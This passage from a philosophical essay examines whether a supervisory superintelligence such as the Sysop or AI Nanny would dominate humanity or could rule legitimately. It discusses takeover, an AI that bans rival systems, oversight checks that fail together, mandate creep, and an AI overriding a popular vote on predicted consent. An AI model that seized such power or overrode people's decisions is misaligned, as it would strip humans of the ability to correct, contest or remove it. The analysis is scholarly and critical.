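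Such a husband could have issued Yudkowsky's challenge by asking his wife to name one thing that she should be able to do but that he would not let her do. She would have had no answer, yet she would still have been under his power. The challenge is therefore a fairly good argument against people who fear interference, apart from awkward cases such as leaving for good, but it does not answer republicans, who object to domination and therefore to what the Sysop *could* forbid.

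Some of the Sysop's supporters also saw that it would involve power. A member who signed as Reason argued that a libertarian society needs someone to coerce the people who would replace it with another system, and that the Sysop was a technological version of this. The next day, in August 2001, one defender wrote that the Sysop was not about "forcing" anything, since everyone would be free to live as they liked. The two statements are easy to reconcile if freedom means non-interference for peaceful people, but much harder to reconcile if it means having no master.

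### Sparrow's argument

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers took control, humans might survive as their pets, "if we're lucky". Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that even the lucky outcome would be a disaster. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it wants to.
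2. Power is arbitrary unless something forces it to respect the interests and opinions of the people it affects, which requires that they be able to contest its decisions effectively.
3. Humans could not effectively contest the decisions of a superintelligence, because it could defeat any attempt to limit its power.
4. Making the superintelligence friendly would change what it wanted to do but not what it was able to do.

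A friendly superintelligence would therefore dominate everyone, and nobody under it would be free. Sparrow concludes that people who think superintelligence is a real prospect should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

The first two premises come from Pettit. Sparrow takes the third from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who worry about friendliness because they think nobody could control a superintelligence by force. They can therefore hardly reject this premise. The argument might not apply to Goertzel's AI Nanny if humans could overrule it or shut it down, but then a determined state might be able to do the same.

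Sparrow considers several ways of resisting his conclusion. A friendly AI might interfere only when it was in people's interests, but he answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It might ask people what they wanted and then carry out their decisions, as a civil service does. Sparrow thinks there is something in this, but he points out that a government has to do more than listen. If citizens reject its reasons, they must be able to stop it, and in the last resort to overthrow it. (Whether an AI could even give reasons that citizens understood is a question about its legitimacy.)

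The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas to their limits, but he maintains that people would still be unfree if the AI could harm them if it ever wanted to. He concedes only that freedom might survive if the AI's design made it *impossible* for it to want to act against human interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a design on a superintelligence. Even if someone could, the AI's fixed idea of human interests might differ from what people actually cared about.

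Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend negative liberty, have published replies to Pettit that also apply to Sparrow. They argue that negative liberty can explain what is wrong with having a kind master. A slave can probably do many things, but she cannot do them and also stop humouring her owner, so his power rules out some combinations of actions. On their view, her freedom depends on how likely he is to interfere, and with what. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence's power might reduce people's freedom very little if it had no interest in flattery and would almost certainly leave them alone.

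Sparrow still expects people to flatter the AI. He uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He argues that nobody could do so with a superintelligence, and that people might try to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners, in case it turned against them. This prediction could be wrong. After living safely under the AI for several generations, people might take it for granted, as we do the electricity grid, and not try to please it. But in the early years, when nobody could be sure of its motives, Sparrow's prediction seems very plausible.

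Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) argues that any group strong enough to protect people from domination is also strong enough to dominate them. In a democracy, for example, a large majority could enslave the rest if it chose to. If the capacity to interfere takes away freedom, perhaps nobody has ever been free, and a supervisory AI would change less than Sparrow suggests. A republican can answer that a majority has to organise first, which takes time, gives warning and requires millions of people to go along with it, whereas a superintelligence would only have to change its mind. On this view domination is a matter of degree, as Pettit's phrase "to the extent that" allows, and a superintelligence would dominate people far more than a democratic majority does.

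If domination has degrees, however, Sparrow's comparison is incomplete. Many people already live at the mercy of violent husbands, employers or secret police. A Sysop would end much of this power by preventing humans from coercing one another. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that he had far fewer choices in existing society than he would have inside a friendly singleton. Exchanging several cruel masters for one benevolent one would be an enormous improvement for a prisoner in a labour camp, even by republican standards, but living under a Sysop might be a serious loss for a citizen protected by the courts and elections of a well-run democracy.

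### Murder, rival AIs and real danger

A supervisor might run for a thousand years without ever intervening. If it has rules that nobody breaks, it still removes some options, because anyone who tried a forbidden act would fail. Isaiah Berlin, who made the term negative liberty famous, thought that freedom depends on which doors are open, whether or not anyone walks through them. But if the supervisor has no rules and would never stop anybody, it removes no options. On the non-interference view, people are then exactly as free as they would be without it. A republican, who defines freedom as non-domination, has to say that they are unfree, even though the AI's power makes no difference to what they do. The non-domination view is least plausible in this case. It becomes more plausible if people cannot know that the AI will stay inactive, because they then have to make plans while worrying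 about how it might react.

A supervisor that blocked only murder would probably increase freedom as non-interference, since murder ends all of the victim's choices. But in June 2002, Eugen Leitl told Yudkowsky on the Extropians list that absolute control and absolute enforcement were intrinsically evil, whoever exercised them. Yudkowsky saw no moral difference between giving a gunman an error message and threatening him with life in prison, except that the error message worked better and caused less fear and pain. He also asked why outlawing slavery effectively should be worse than outlawing it imperfectly, as existing societies do. He did object to altering people's plans inside their heads, which he called "entirely evil".

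That question is difficult to answer for a good law, but Leitl's objection is stronger when the law is bad. Before the American Civil War, people who helped slaves escape were breaking federal law, and many succeeded because enforcement was imperfect. A perfect enforcer of the same laws would have stopped every escape. Even a rule against murder requires disputed judgements about abortion, assisted dying and killing in war. A republican would want to know who makes those judgements, and whether the supervisor can block only murder or could block other things but chooses not to. If citizens wrote the rule, could change it and had built a machine that could only enforce it, the rule would be much like an ordinary law. The Sysop, however, would control all matter and would block only murder by its own choice.

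A woman who wants to build a rival AI, as powerful as the supervisor but with no hostile purpose, meets Yudkowsky's challenge more directly than Bradbury or Corwin did. The supervisor would probably stop her, which is interference. Yudkowsky could reply that she should be stopped, because her AI might not share her good intentions. States forbid private nuclear weapons for a similar reason, but citizens of a democracy can still remove the government that disarmed them. A rival superintelligence may be the only thing that could check the supervisor, so banning rivals to protect people from a dangerous AI also makes them permanently dependent on the existing one. A republican will regard this ban as the most important rule in the system, though someone who trusts the supervisor will consider it a small loss of liberty.

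Worley's preference for freedom with danger raises another difficulty, because a supervisor might allow a community real risks but could not give it an unsupervised world. If a group of mountaineers wants to climb without any chance of rescue, a supervisor that respects consent can leave them to fall. Atkins thought that a Sysop facing a danger it could not remove would tell the people affected and let them decide what to do. So the non-interference view can accommodate the climbers, at least until they have children, who have not consented. But the climbers would face only the dangers that the supervisor had decided to permit, and they would know it. They could not easily choose to forget this. Yudkowsky thought that people could enter realistic simulated worlds, but that most would have to remember enough of the real one to go on consenting. Only people whose simulated selves would also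 agree could lose that knowledge completely.

### The laws of physics

Yudkowsky compared an AI's enforcement of rules to physical laws such as gravity, which restricts everyone but which nobody calls a tyrant. When Leitl said that absolute enforcement was evil, Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. He had developed the comparison in December 2001, while giving up on the Sysop Scenario. He wrote that the motives of an AI that does not want to boss people around could be as solid a safeguard as a physical impossibility, and that it might make no difference to anyone whether a rule against hurting people came from a mind's decisions, an unconscious program or altered physics. He also asked when a law of physics had last decided to interfere with a falling rock.

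Both theories of freedom distinguish physical limits from limits imposed by people. Gravity limits what a person can do, but it does not interfere with or dominate anyone, because it has no will. If the AI's behaviour were as fixed as gravity, people would have no master to please, and much of the republican objection would disappear.

But Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to reconsider its role if the role stopped serving friendly ends, which a law of physics cannot do. If the AI can change the rules when it judges them wrong, people depend on its judgement, and Pettit's definition of domination applies. If it cannot change them, it may no longer dominate anyone, but any mistake in the original rules will last as long as the AI does. Sparrow reaches much the same choice when he considers an AI whose design fixes its desires. Worley's variant of the Sysop, which has no conscious mind in control,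 does not avoid this choice, because the programmers would still have chosen rules for everyone who came after them.

Atkins preferred to compare the Sysop to the United States Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. The comparison helps his opponents at least as much, because Americans have amended their constitution 27 times, and it works only if judges, officials and voters uphold it.

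### "A God to rule us all"

The argument came up again in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog. In a December post, Hanson described Yudkowsky's vision: a small team of geniuses builds an AI that takes over the world and becomes "a God to rule us all". In Hanson's description, the AI would love what the team had told it to love if they were wise, but the universe would become a horror if they were not.

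In his reply, *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky insisted that he was strongly individualistic. His most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and tried to act on his behalf. He imagined that a good superintelligence would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and finally vanish when nobody needed it. He argued that it would be unfair to call this a God to rule over everyone unless one also called the fact that humans age and die a malevolent God.

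An AI that vanished would dominate nobody afterwards, so vanishing answers a republican better than the invisible interface does. But Yudkowsky could not promise that the AI would vanish, because he believed that programmers must not build their personal values into it, and he counted his preference that it vanish as one of them. Whether the AI withdrew would depend on what it concluded humanity would want on reflection.

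Hanson replied that a preference for following everyone's considered wishes was still Yudkowsky's own preference. He said many people would not be grateful for it and would see an attempt to put such an AI in control as an act of war. Yudkowsky objected that someone who divides a pie into equal shares is not morally equivalent to someone who seizes all of it. By Hanson's reasoning, he argued, one could call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. A reader retorted that Washington had crushed the Whiskey Rebellion, an uprising of farmers against the new federal government. Washington also needed soldiers who would obey him and voters who would elect him. Equal shares of the pie are fair, but if only one person can ever cut it, everyone else depends on him to remain fair.

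A few days later, in *Not Taking Over the World*, Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do if someone gave him unlimited power. He argued that doing nothing would also be a choice, because it would leave the sick to die. He added that anyone with unlimited power who monitored or restrained people to prevent rebellion could not claim this was necessary, and so would be a tyrant. This is a demanding standard for a supervisor, but it too concerns how someone uses the power, not whether anyone should have it.

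Hanson was less opposed than his phrase suggests. He compared the situation to people standing around a ring that would make its owner all-powerful. He would grab the ring if he thought that no deal was possible and that someone worse was about to take it, and he accepted that the others might kill him first. He also approved of Yudkowsky's working on such plans, though he thought the scenario unlikely. His example shows the limits of Sparrow's argument. If some superintelligence is bound to have absolute power, people cannot have freedom as non-domination and can only try to get the best possible master. Sparrow would prefer states to ban work on AI, as they ban chemical and biological weapons. Whether that is realistic depends on whether states could enforce the ban without building a supervisor to do it.

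### Achievement and meaning

People who dislike the idea of a supervisory AI often worry that life under it would be too easy to mean anything. This worry is separate from domination, because a composer can write great music under a dictator who might arrest him tomorrow, and a rich man whom nobody dominates can be bored and useless.

People may feel that nothing is left for them to do if an AI cures diseases, makes every discovery and supplies whatever they ask for, even if it has no power to forbid anything. A supervisor that only prevented violence would leave them nearly all of their present ambitions and obstacles. Goertzel's AI Nanny would also work to abolish disease and scarcity, so it raises this problem more than a supervisor with narrower duties would.

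In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky agreed that some kinds of maturity now require very unpleasant experiences, but he regarded this as a flaw in human minds that technology could repair. He expected people to keep growing in intelligence and strength of personality without limit. In 2008, though, he also accepted that people are happier when they steer their own lives and do interesting work of their own. An AI that solved every problem for them could therefore make them less happy without coercing anyone, and a wise one might leave many problems unsolved. Chess suggests that it would not have to leave all of them. Computers have been better than the best human players for decades, and millions of people still play because they want to win the game themselves.

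If an AI made war impossible, peace would no longer be something nations had achieved by learning to trust one another. Courage in defence of other people would also lose much of its purpose. Everyday moral choice would mostly survive, as long as the AI blocked only actions and left people's thoughts alone. If the AI stopped a man's gun from firing, he would still have decided to pull the trigger, and most people who never kill anyone refrain for reasons other than expecting to fail.

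## Whether such an authority could be legitimate

People might gladly obey a supervisory AI even if it had no right to rule them. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, imagines a superintelligence that has ended a third world war and prevented a dozen others. It then decides that 100 named people must die the next day for the good of future generations. By then nobody questions its ethics, and much of the public might accept the decision, but their awe would hardly give the AI a right to kill those people.

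Public approval counts for even less if the AI helped to produce it. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that people's acceptance of a power does not justify it if the power produced that acceptance. A supervisor that talked to everyone every day could shape their opinions without lying.

The right to rule therefore has to come from something other than popularity. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher sorts theories of legitimacy into those based only on results, those based only on procedure, and those based on both, and he favours the last kind. A court that tortured witnesses would not seem legitimate even if its verdicts were more accurate, nor would a court that treated everyone with respect but reached disastrous verdicts.

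### Rawls and Habermas

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when exercised under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Those who exercise it must be able to justify it by "public reason", meaning reasons that citizens can follow whatever their religion or philosophy.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this to a fairly modest supervisor whose constitution limits it to a few tasks, such as monitoring existential risks or verifying treaties. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve it, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that it is at least trying to do its job. He distinguishes two reasons citizens might be unable to understand its reasoning. The reasoning might be opaque because engineers lack the tools to read it, a problem better tools could fix,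 or it might be incomprehensible because no human could follow it even with full access. A judge's 200-page opinion is difficult but not incomprehensible in this sense, because a diligent reader can follow it. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, since its advantage lies in thinking in ways humans cannot, and he concludes that it fails Rawls's test.

That conclusion is premature, because Rawls's test applies to the essentials of a constitution and does not require citizens to understand every decision made under it. Citizens could endorse a ban on making pandemic viruses, and an AI to enforce it, for reasons that anyone can understand. They do not always need to know how the AI reached a conclusion. It may be unable to explain why it picked one laboratory out of thousands, but inspectors can test what they find in the laboratory's freezer. They could not run such a test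 if the AI forbade a line of research because of where it might lead in thirty years. A supervisor that enforces specific public bans is therefore much easier to justify than one that decides what to ban.

Rawls himself would probably have resisted both. He followed Immanuel Kant in thinking that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire troubled by civil wars. A supervisory AI might avoid the civil wars, but the objection about despotism would remain.

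For Jürgen Habermas, legitimate law has to come out of discussion among free and equal citizens. A supervisor's rules could fail this test even if everyone found them reasonable, because nobody had debated them. Rost says that an AI fails it because it takes no part in human communication, but a supervisor might be able to argue fluently in every language. A better reason is that it would not be the citizens' equal in a debate, because it could impose its conclusion whatever they said.

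The AI might pass Habermas's test if it only enforced laws that people had made. But no forum exists in which eight billion people debate as equals. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu has the same vote as India, and many delegates represent unelected governments. General laws also need interpreting, and whoever decides which research counts as "dangerous" makes part of the law. The test is a demanding ideal, and much existing international law fails it for similar reasons, so failing it is not an objection specific to machines.

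### Raz and Estlund

Joseph Raz's "service conception" is the main theory of legitimate authority most favourable to a supervisory AI. It holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. A woman who wants to avoid poisoning her family does better to trust the regulator's list of banned additives than to study chemistry, so the regulator has authority over her on that subject. Raz accepted that an expert pharmacologist might owe the same regulator less deference. An AI that knew more about engineered viruses than every virologist would therefore have authority over all of them on that subject. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, so the AI would gain no authority over whom people marry.

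Rost argues that people must be able to assess the authority's record independently, even if they do not understand its reasoning. He points out that a superintelligence could change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and could influence the measures people used to judge it.

A supervisory AI would also have difficulty showing that it works, because its main benefit would be disasters that do not happen. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without it were 1% a year. There would then be about a 60% chance of fifty quiet years even if the supervisor did nothing, so such a period would be weak evidence that it was useful. That chance would fall below 5% only after 299 quiet years, or after 29 if the yearly risk were 10%. The AI could publish the plots it had stopped, which would be good evidence if independent inspectors could confirm them.

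David Estlund denies that good judgement confers a right to rule, and calls the inference from one to the other the "expert/boss fallacy". He rejects the argument that because political questions have better and worse answers, and some people know the better ones, decisions would be more legitimate if those people made them. Estlund can grant that experts exist and still object that a procedure must be justifiable to the people it binds, in terms they can accept, and that they may reasonably refuse to defer to somebody's claim to know best.

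Rost illustrates the distinction with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult the program's scores when sentencing, but not treat them as determining the sentence. Later research found the program no more accurate than untrained volunteers, but even perfect accuracy would not have given the company that sold it the right to send people to prison.

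Estlund's objection defeats any argument that rests on intelligence alone. It is much weaker against an AI whose claim to authority rests on a treaty or a vote, even if people chose it for its intelligence.

### The threat of algocracy

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind public decisions, and so shape what people within the system can do. He does not mean a machine that seizes power. His argument, modelled on Estlund's, is short:

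1. Legitimate procedures for making decisions must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.
3. Therefore such reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Amazon's warehouse software puts each item wherever there is room, so a book may lie beside a toaster. Workers understand that this is meant to save space and time, but they cannot find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public bodies could come to depend on software in the same way, through a series of sensible steps. A supervisory AI might likewise be established gradually, with no single moment at which anybody could refuse it.

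The argument depends on how much citizens must understand for an authority to be legitimate. Danaher thinks they need to be able to examine and challenge the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders, though not every detail, and that just knowing what the program does is not enough.

He does not recommend giving up the algorithms, because they can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and might be less prejudiced than officials. But he finds every way of living with them unsatisfactory. If humans review the decisions, power passes to the few experts who can follow them. Drugs or implants that modestly improved people's thinking would still leave people far behind the machines. Citizens could record officials with their own cameras, but this would give them data without helping them understand it. They could each have an AI assistant to explain things, but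 they might then defer to the assistant. When humans and computers played chess as a team, strong players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer.

AI assistants look more useful now than they did in 2016, since anyone can ask one to explain a statute in plain words. But an assistant that checks a supervisory AI would have to be independent of it and clever enough to find its mistakes. A supervisor that bans rival superintelligences would probably ban the assistants best able to check it.

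*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without engaging with political philosophy. Danaher does engage with it, but Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks he oversimplifies. Volkov argues that opaque government is illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to be subject to these constraints in the relevant sense. If an opaque program breaks no duty, as a minister does when she hides her reasons, critics may need a new argument.

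Opponents of a supervisory AI can base an objection on the duties of the people who install it. A government that owes its citizens an explanation for a decision still owes it after handing the decision to software that cannot give one. This objection works as long as some government remains responsible, but it weakens as the people who installed the AI die and the AI continues to rule.

### When all the checks fail together

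Rost tests his modest supervisor against five criteria besides legitimacy. Overseers should be able to hold it to account, and to correct it or shut it down. It should not dominate people. It should leave to local and national governments whatever they can handle, and the wider system should survive its failure. He thinks accountability and correction depend on technical progress, and that better institutions might solve the problems of local power and resilience. But he finds no theory that explains how people could understand or contest a ruler far more capable than they are.

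His most original point is that the safeguards on a superintelligence would tend to fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge what the AI is doing. By contrast, if a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace him, so one check makes up for another. Suppose three checks each miss a serious abuse 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it in 1 of 1,000 cases. If they all rely on one skill that the overseers lack 10% of the time, all three miss it in 100 of 1,000.

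Rost also describes how a limited mandate could grow. Legislatures that see the AI succeed may give it more tasks. In a crisis, it may exceed its powers and receive approval afterwards. And no clear line separates preventing pandemics, for example, from running hospitals. Citizens might approve every extension of its powers and still end up with a ruler they would never have chosen.

Critics may say that Rost guaranteed his result by applying standards from democratic theory to something he had defined as beyond human understanding. He answers, correctly, that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions, but this does not fully meet the objection. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the AI well enough for oversight to work, so oversight fails almost by definition. It is still an open question whether a supervisor must be that far beyond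 humans to be useful. Goertzel's AI Nanny would exceed humans by perhaps as much as humans exceed apes, and apes could not oversee humans. A narrower system that only counted chips or screened DNA orders might stay well within human oversight.

### Legitimacy as a limit on what is feasible

The theories so far concern whether a supervisor would have the right to rule. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI without legitimacy may not work. They call an AI "solipsistic" if its developers train it as if the world would not react to it. In one of their examples, competing booking systems reserve restaurant tables they may not need, and the restaurants respond by overbooking. Diners then cannot get into half-empty restaurants, even though every program does its job perfectly.

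Trivedi and colleagues doubt that even a very clever AI would predict these reactions, because people change their behaviour once they know that something is predicting it. They argue that legitimacy would constrain even a perfect predictor, since it limits the solutions available and is not just another preference to weigh against efficiency. People affected by a decision need a chance to contribute what they know, contest the result and demand reasons. An AI that denies them this chance can undermine the legal order it is meant to protect, even if its answer is right.

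The objection from legitimacy makes two claims. The first is that an arrangement stops working when people come to see it as illegitimate, because they resist it, get around it or withdraw. This is a strong argument against imposing an AI Nanny, which would need technicians, officials and governments to cooperate for years, but a weak one against a Sysop that controls matter directly and needs nobody's help. The second claim is that open societies do not permit anyone to impose solutions in this way. This may well be correct, but it concerns only what a supervisor is permitted to do, and a sufficiently powerful AI could work very well without being legitimate.

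Trivedi and colleagues also stress that AI systems change what people want while serving their wants. A generation that grew up under a supervisor might sincerely approve of it, but neither they nor anyone else could easily tell how much of that approval the supervisor had caused.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal would base the AI's actions on what people would want if they knew more. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and still hands him box A has not given him what he wants. Fred's "extrapolated volition" is what he would choose if he knew better.

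The AI would make the same kind of prediction for all of humanity, working out what people would want if they were better informed, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had matured further in one another's company. It would act where those wishes agreed. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this would not be a simple majority vote. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and harmlessly. Yudkowsky meant the proposal as a starting point and not a constitution. He wrote on a mailing list that June that the question is what extrapolated humanity would *decide*, and that it might decide on something other than an AI, so it could either approve or reject a Sysop.

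The best argument for the scheme is about fairness. Yudkowsky asks what advice you would give to programmers whose values you detest (his example is al-Qaeda) if they were about to build the first superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. You would tell them to allow for their own errors and to consult everyone, since telling them to put you in charge would be pointless. You should then follow the same advice yourself. The reasoning resembles Rawls's device of choosing a society's rules without knowing your place in it. If rival groups accepted it, they would have less reason to fight over who programs the AI.

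But the scheme guarantees nobody any rights. Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. When a reader objected, he replied that writing in a bill of rights would amount to taking over the world, and that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He also thought the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. He hoped its rules for daily life would be few and easy to learn, but by the standards of Rawls and Danaher, citizens must also be able to examine the reasons for the rules.

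### Refusing now what one would accept later

Suppose a country of ten million people votes 70% to 30% against letting the supervisory AI monitor its homes and laboratories. The AI calculates that 90% of them would agree if they properly understood what new viruses can do. May it monitor them anyway?

The answer depends on what Yudkowsky calls distance, or how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to people as they are now. If the voters refused because they wrongly believed the sensors send video to the police, the AI could correct the mistake and ask for another vote. It would then have their actual consent and would not need hypothetical consent. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, they could not make sense of their own extrapolated wish. So the prediction replaces consent mainly when the voters cannot check it.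 The main exception is an emergency, when they could understand the reasons but there is no time to explain them.

The refusal may not come from ignorance, since some voters would understand the viruses perfectly and still prefer the danger to being watched. The extrapolation should then support their refusal. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* at first said that the AI needs less agreement to prevent something specific than to steer humanity in a particular direction. Monitoring every home both prevents an epidemic and steers everyone into a life under observation, so the rule gives different answers depending on how one describes the policy. Yudkowsky soon removed the rule from the core of the proposal but kept it as something that humanity might choose later.

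He thinks that between human beings, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at judging what others would want and too fond of interfering. He exempts the AI from this rule: "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies." The exemption is reasonable if the AI extrapolates accurately, but the ten million voters cannot check whether it does.

Consent is something a person does, so even an accurate prediction that she would agree is not consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point when he argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A woman might sell her house at once if she knew about the motorway planned behind it, but this does not entitle a buyer to move in and leave the money on the table. When she consents, she can attach conditions and often change her mind later. A prediction about her gives her neither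 power.

A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would agree, but has to stop if the patient wakes up and refuses further treatment. Defenders of hypothetical consent often cite the unconscious patient, but the voters are like the patient who has woken up, because they have already answered.

They can also point out that no state has the actual consent of all its citizens. David Hume compared people who supposedly consent by staying in a country to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. This is a good argument against requiring unanimous consent, but it does not show that a prediction can replace actual consent. Existing states can offer elections, courts and the prospect of a different government, and a supervisor would need something comparable.

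Estlund objects to rule by experts, but he offers what may be the best reply. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help with the injured. It would be wrong of the passenger to refuse, so refusing does not release him from her authority. A country that rejects monitoring might likewise be wronging everyone its laboratories could kill. Bostrom's reason for allowing no country to opt out is similar. But the reply works only if refusing is wrong and not merely unwise. The flight attendant's authority is also temporary, since it ends when the rescuers arrive.

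Yudkowsky claimed less than any of these defenders. He wrote that his system "has no moral authority", that nobody would be obliged to agree with it, and that he saw it as emergency first aid. The philosopher A. John Simmons argues that being good to have does not give an institution a right to rule a particular person, just as being useful does not give a business a right to bill people. Even if extrapolated volition showed that building the AI was a good idea, that would not by itself give the AI a right to rule the 70% who voted no.

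### An authority that nobody can dismiss

People often give power to others on imperfect evidence, which is sensible when they can take that power back. Suppose a new authority has a 5% chance of turning out badly. If people can dismiss it after five years, the expected misrule is a quarter of a year. If it lasts for 1,000 years regardless, the expected misrule is 50 years. For the longer-lasting authority to match the first, its chance of turning out badly would have to be 0.025%, or 200 times lower, and nobody can currently offer that kind of assurance about an AI.

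Most people under a permanent authority would also be born after its creation. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Madison replied that this would cause constant upheaval, and that later generations inherit benefits as well as burdens. Madison had the stronger argument about ordinary laws, partly because the living can repeal them, but his reply is less reassuring about laws that nobody can repeal.

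*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how advanced AI could lock in a set of values for a very long time. A regime could store a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with copies of it. A world government with no rivals might preserve its constitution almost indefinitely. Two countries could have a machine enforce a treaty that would bind them even if both later regretted it.

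That treaty is close to Yudkowsky's description of the Sysop, and it shows that actual consent can establish a permanent authority without keeping it legitimate. Both countries agreed freely at the start, but a century later neither agrees and the machine still enforces the terms.

Permanence still has a purpose, because a promise that either side can cancel at will does little to prevent a war. People sometimes bind their successors for good reasons. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that abolishes democracy or the protection of human dignity. But it also lets the German people freely adopt a new constitution, and it depends on judges and officials who choose to uphold it. A supervisory AI could remove both the people's ability to replace the rules and officials' ability to refuse to enforce them.

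*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to drive very rapid progress. Humanity would therefore have to choose a permanent authority when it knew least about that authority.

Yudkowsky took this danger seriously. He imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, with federal law imposing racial equality on every state, and asked whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. An AI that had locked in the values of 1800 might still be protecting slavery. He wanted a system that could rewrite itself or shut itself down. Its programmers might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. They could stop the process at any time before the final decision, but they could not steer it. After that decision, they would set the AI "irrevocably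 in motion".

From then on, people could change the system only through its own understanding of what they wanted. "If we scream, the rules change", Yudkowsky wrote, and he expected power to pass to direct voting once people were grown up enough to handle it. But the AI would decide which objections reflected people's real wishes and when people were ready to vote. Similarly, a president could promise to resign as soon as he judged that properly informed voters wanted him to, and still stay in office for life without breaking that promise.

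The dictators of the early Roman republic had more reliable limits. The Romans appointed them in emergencies for at most six months, and Cincinnatus is said to have resigned after sixteen days. Rost argues that the arrangement worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than his fellow citizens, who could shame or punish him if he stayed. Goertzel's AI Nanny would also have a fixed term, but it would last 200 years, or about eight generations. By the end, the Nanny might be the only one able to enforce the limit.

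## What surveys, experiments and public conduct show

No survey measures consent to a supervisory AI, and most respondents would not have heard of the idea before. The available evidence is about much weaker systems, and each kind of evidence has its own limits.

People answering a survey often spend only a few seconds thinking about something they have to imagine. Their answers help to compare countries or follow a trend, but they may change their minds when the thing becomes real. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) cites German research in which about half the public accepted onshore wind farms in general, but only 35% accepted one within 500 metres of their homes.

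Experiments can isolate causes. If researchers describe the same decision to everyone and randomly vary who makes it, they can tell how much the decision-maker matters to participants. But participants are only reading a description, usually of a fairly small decision.

Public conduct is harder to dismiss as idle talk, because people give up time, money or votes when they act. But their motives are often unclear. A woman who campaigns against a data centre may fear superintelligence or a higher electricity bill.

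### AI as an adviser

People are most comfortable with AI that helps them decide for themselves. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that runs international surveys called Global Dialogues, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their communities to make decisions. Nearly half (49.7%) chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf, but only 8.4% chose a human who does so, which is roughly the role of an elected representative. The answers are therefore better evidence of people's wish to decide for themselves than of how they compare AI with politicians.

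The participants were internet users, mostly urban, and 67% were under 35. The Collective Intelligence Project does not present them as a representative sample. Its figures probably overstate acceptance, since younger people tend to be more open to AI.

Advice to politicians is less popular. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan in November 2024, asking how far they would support "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average was 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan, both below the midpoint of 3, and almost half of the British respondents chose the lowest score. People may like AI advice more when it makes them more powerful than when it goes to someone else.

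Many people also want a human involved even when the AI is better at the job. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans who should read their medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than humans. Most (81%) chose a combination of AI and a human, while 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only AI. Wanting both is reasonable if AI and humans make different mistakes, so the result does not necessarily show prejudice against machines.

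*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports three studies in which British participants wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred it to advise these people rather than decide by itself. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found more than 60% of participants would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%.

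If the weights work like votes, an AI with a quarter of the weight wins whenever more than a third of the politicians side with it. It would therefore decide every question on which fewer than two-thirds of them agreed. Some of the people who approved of the arrangement may not have noticed how much power it gives the AI.

### AI proposals that humans approve

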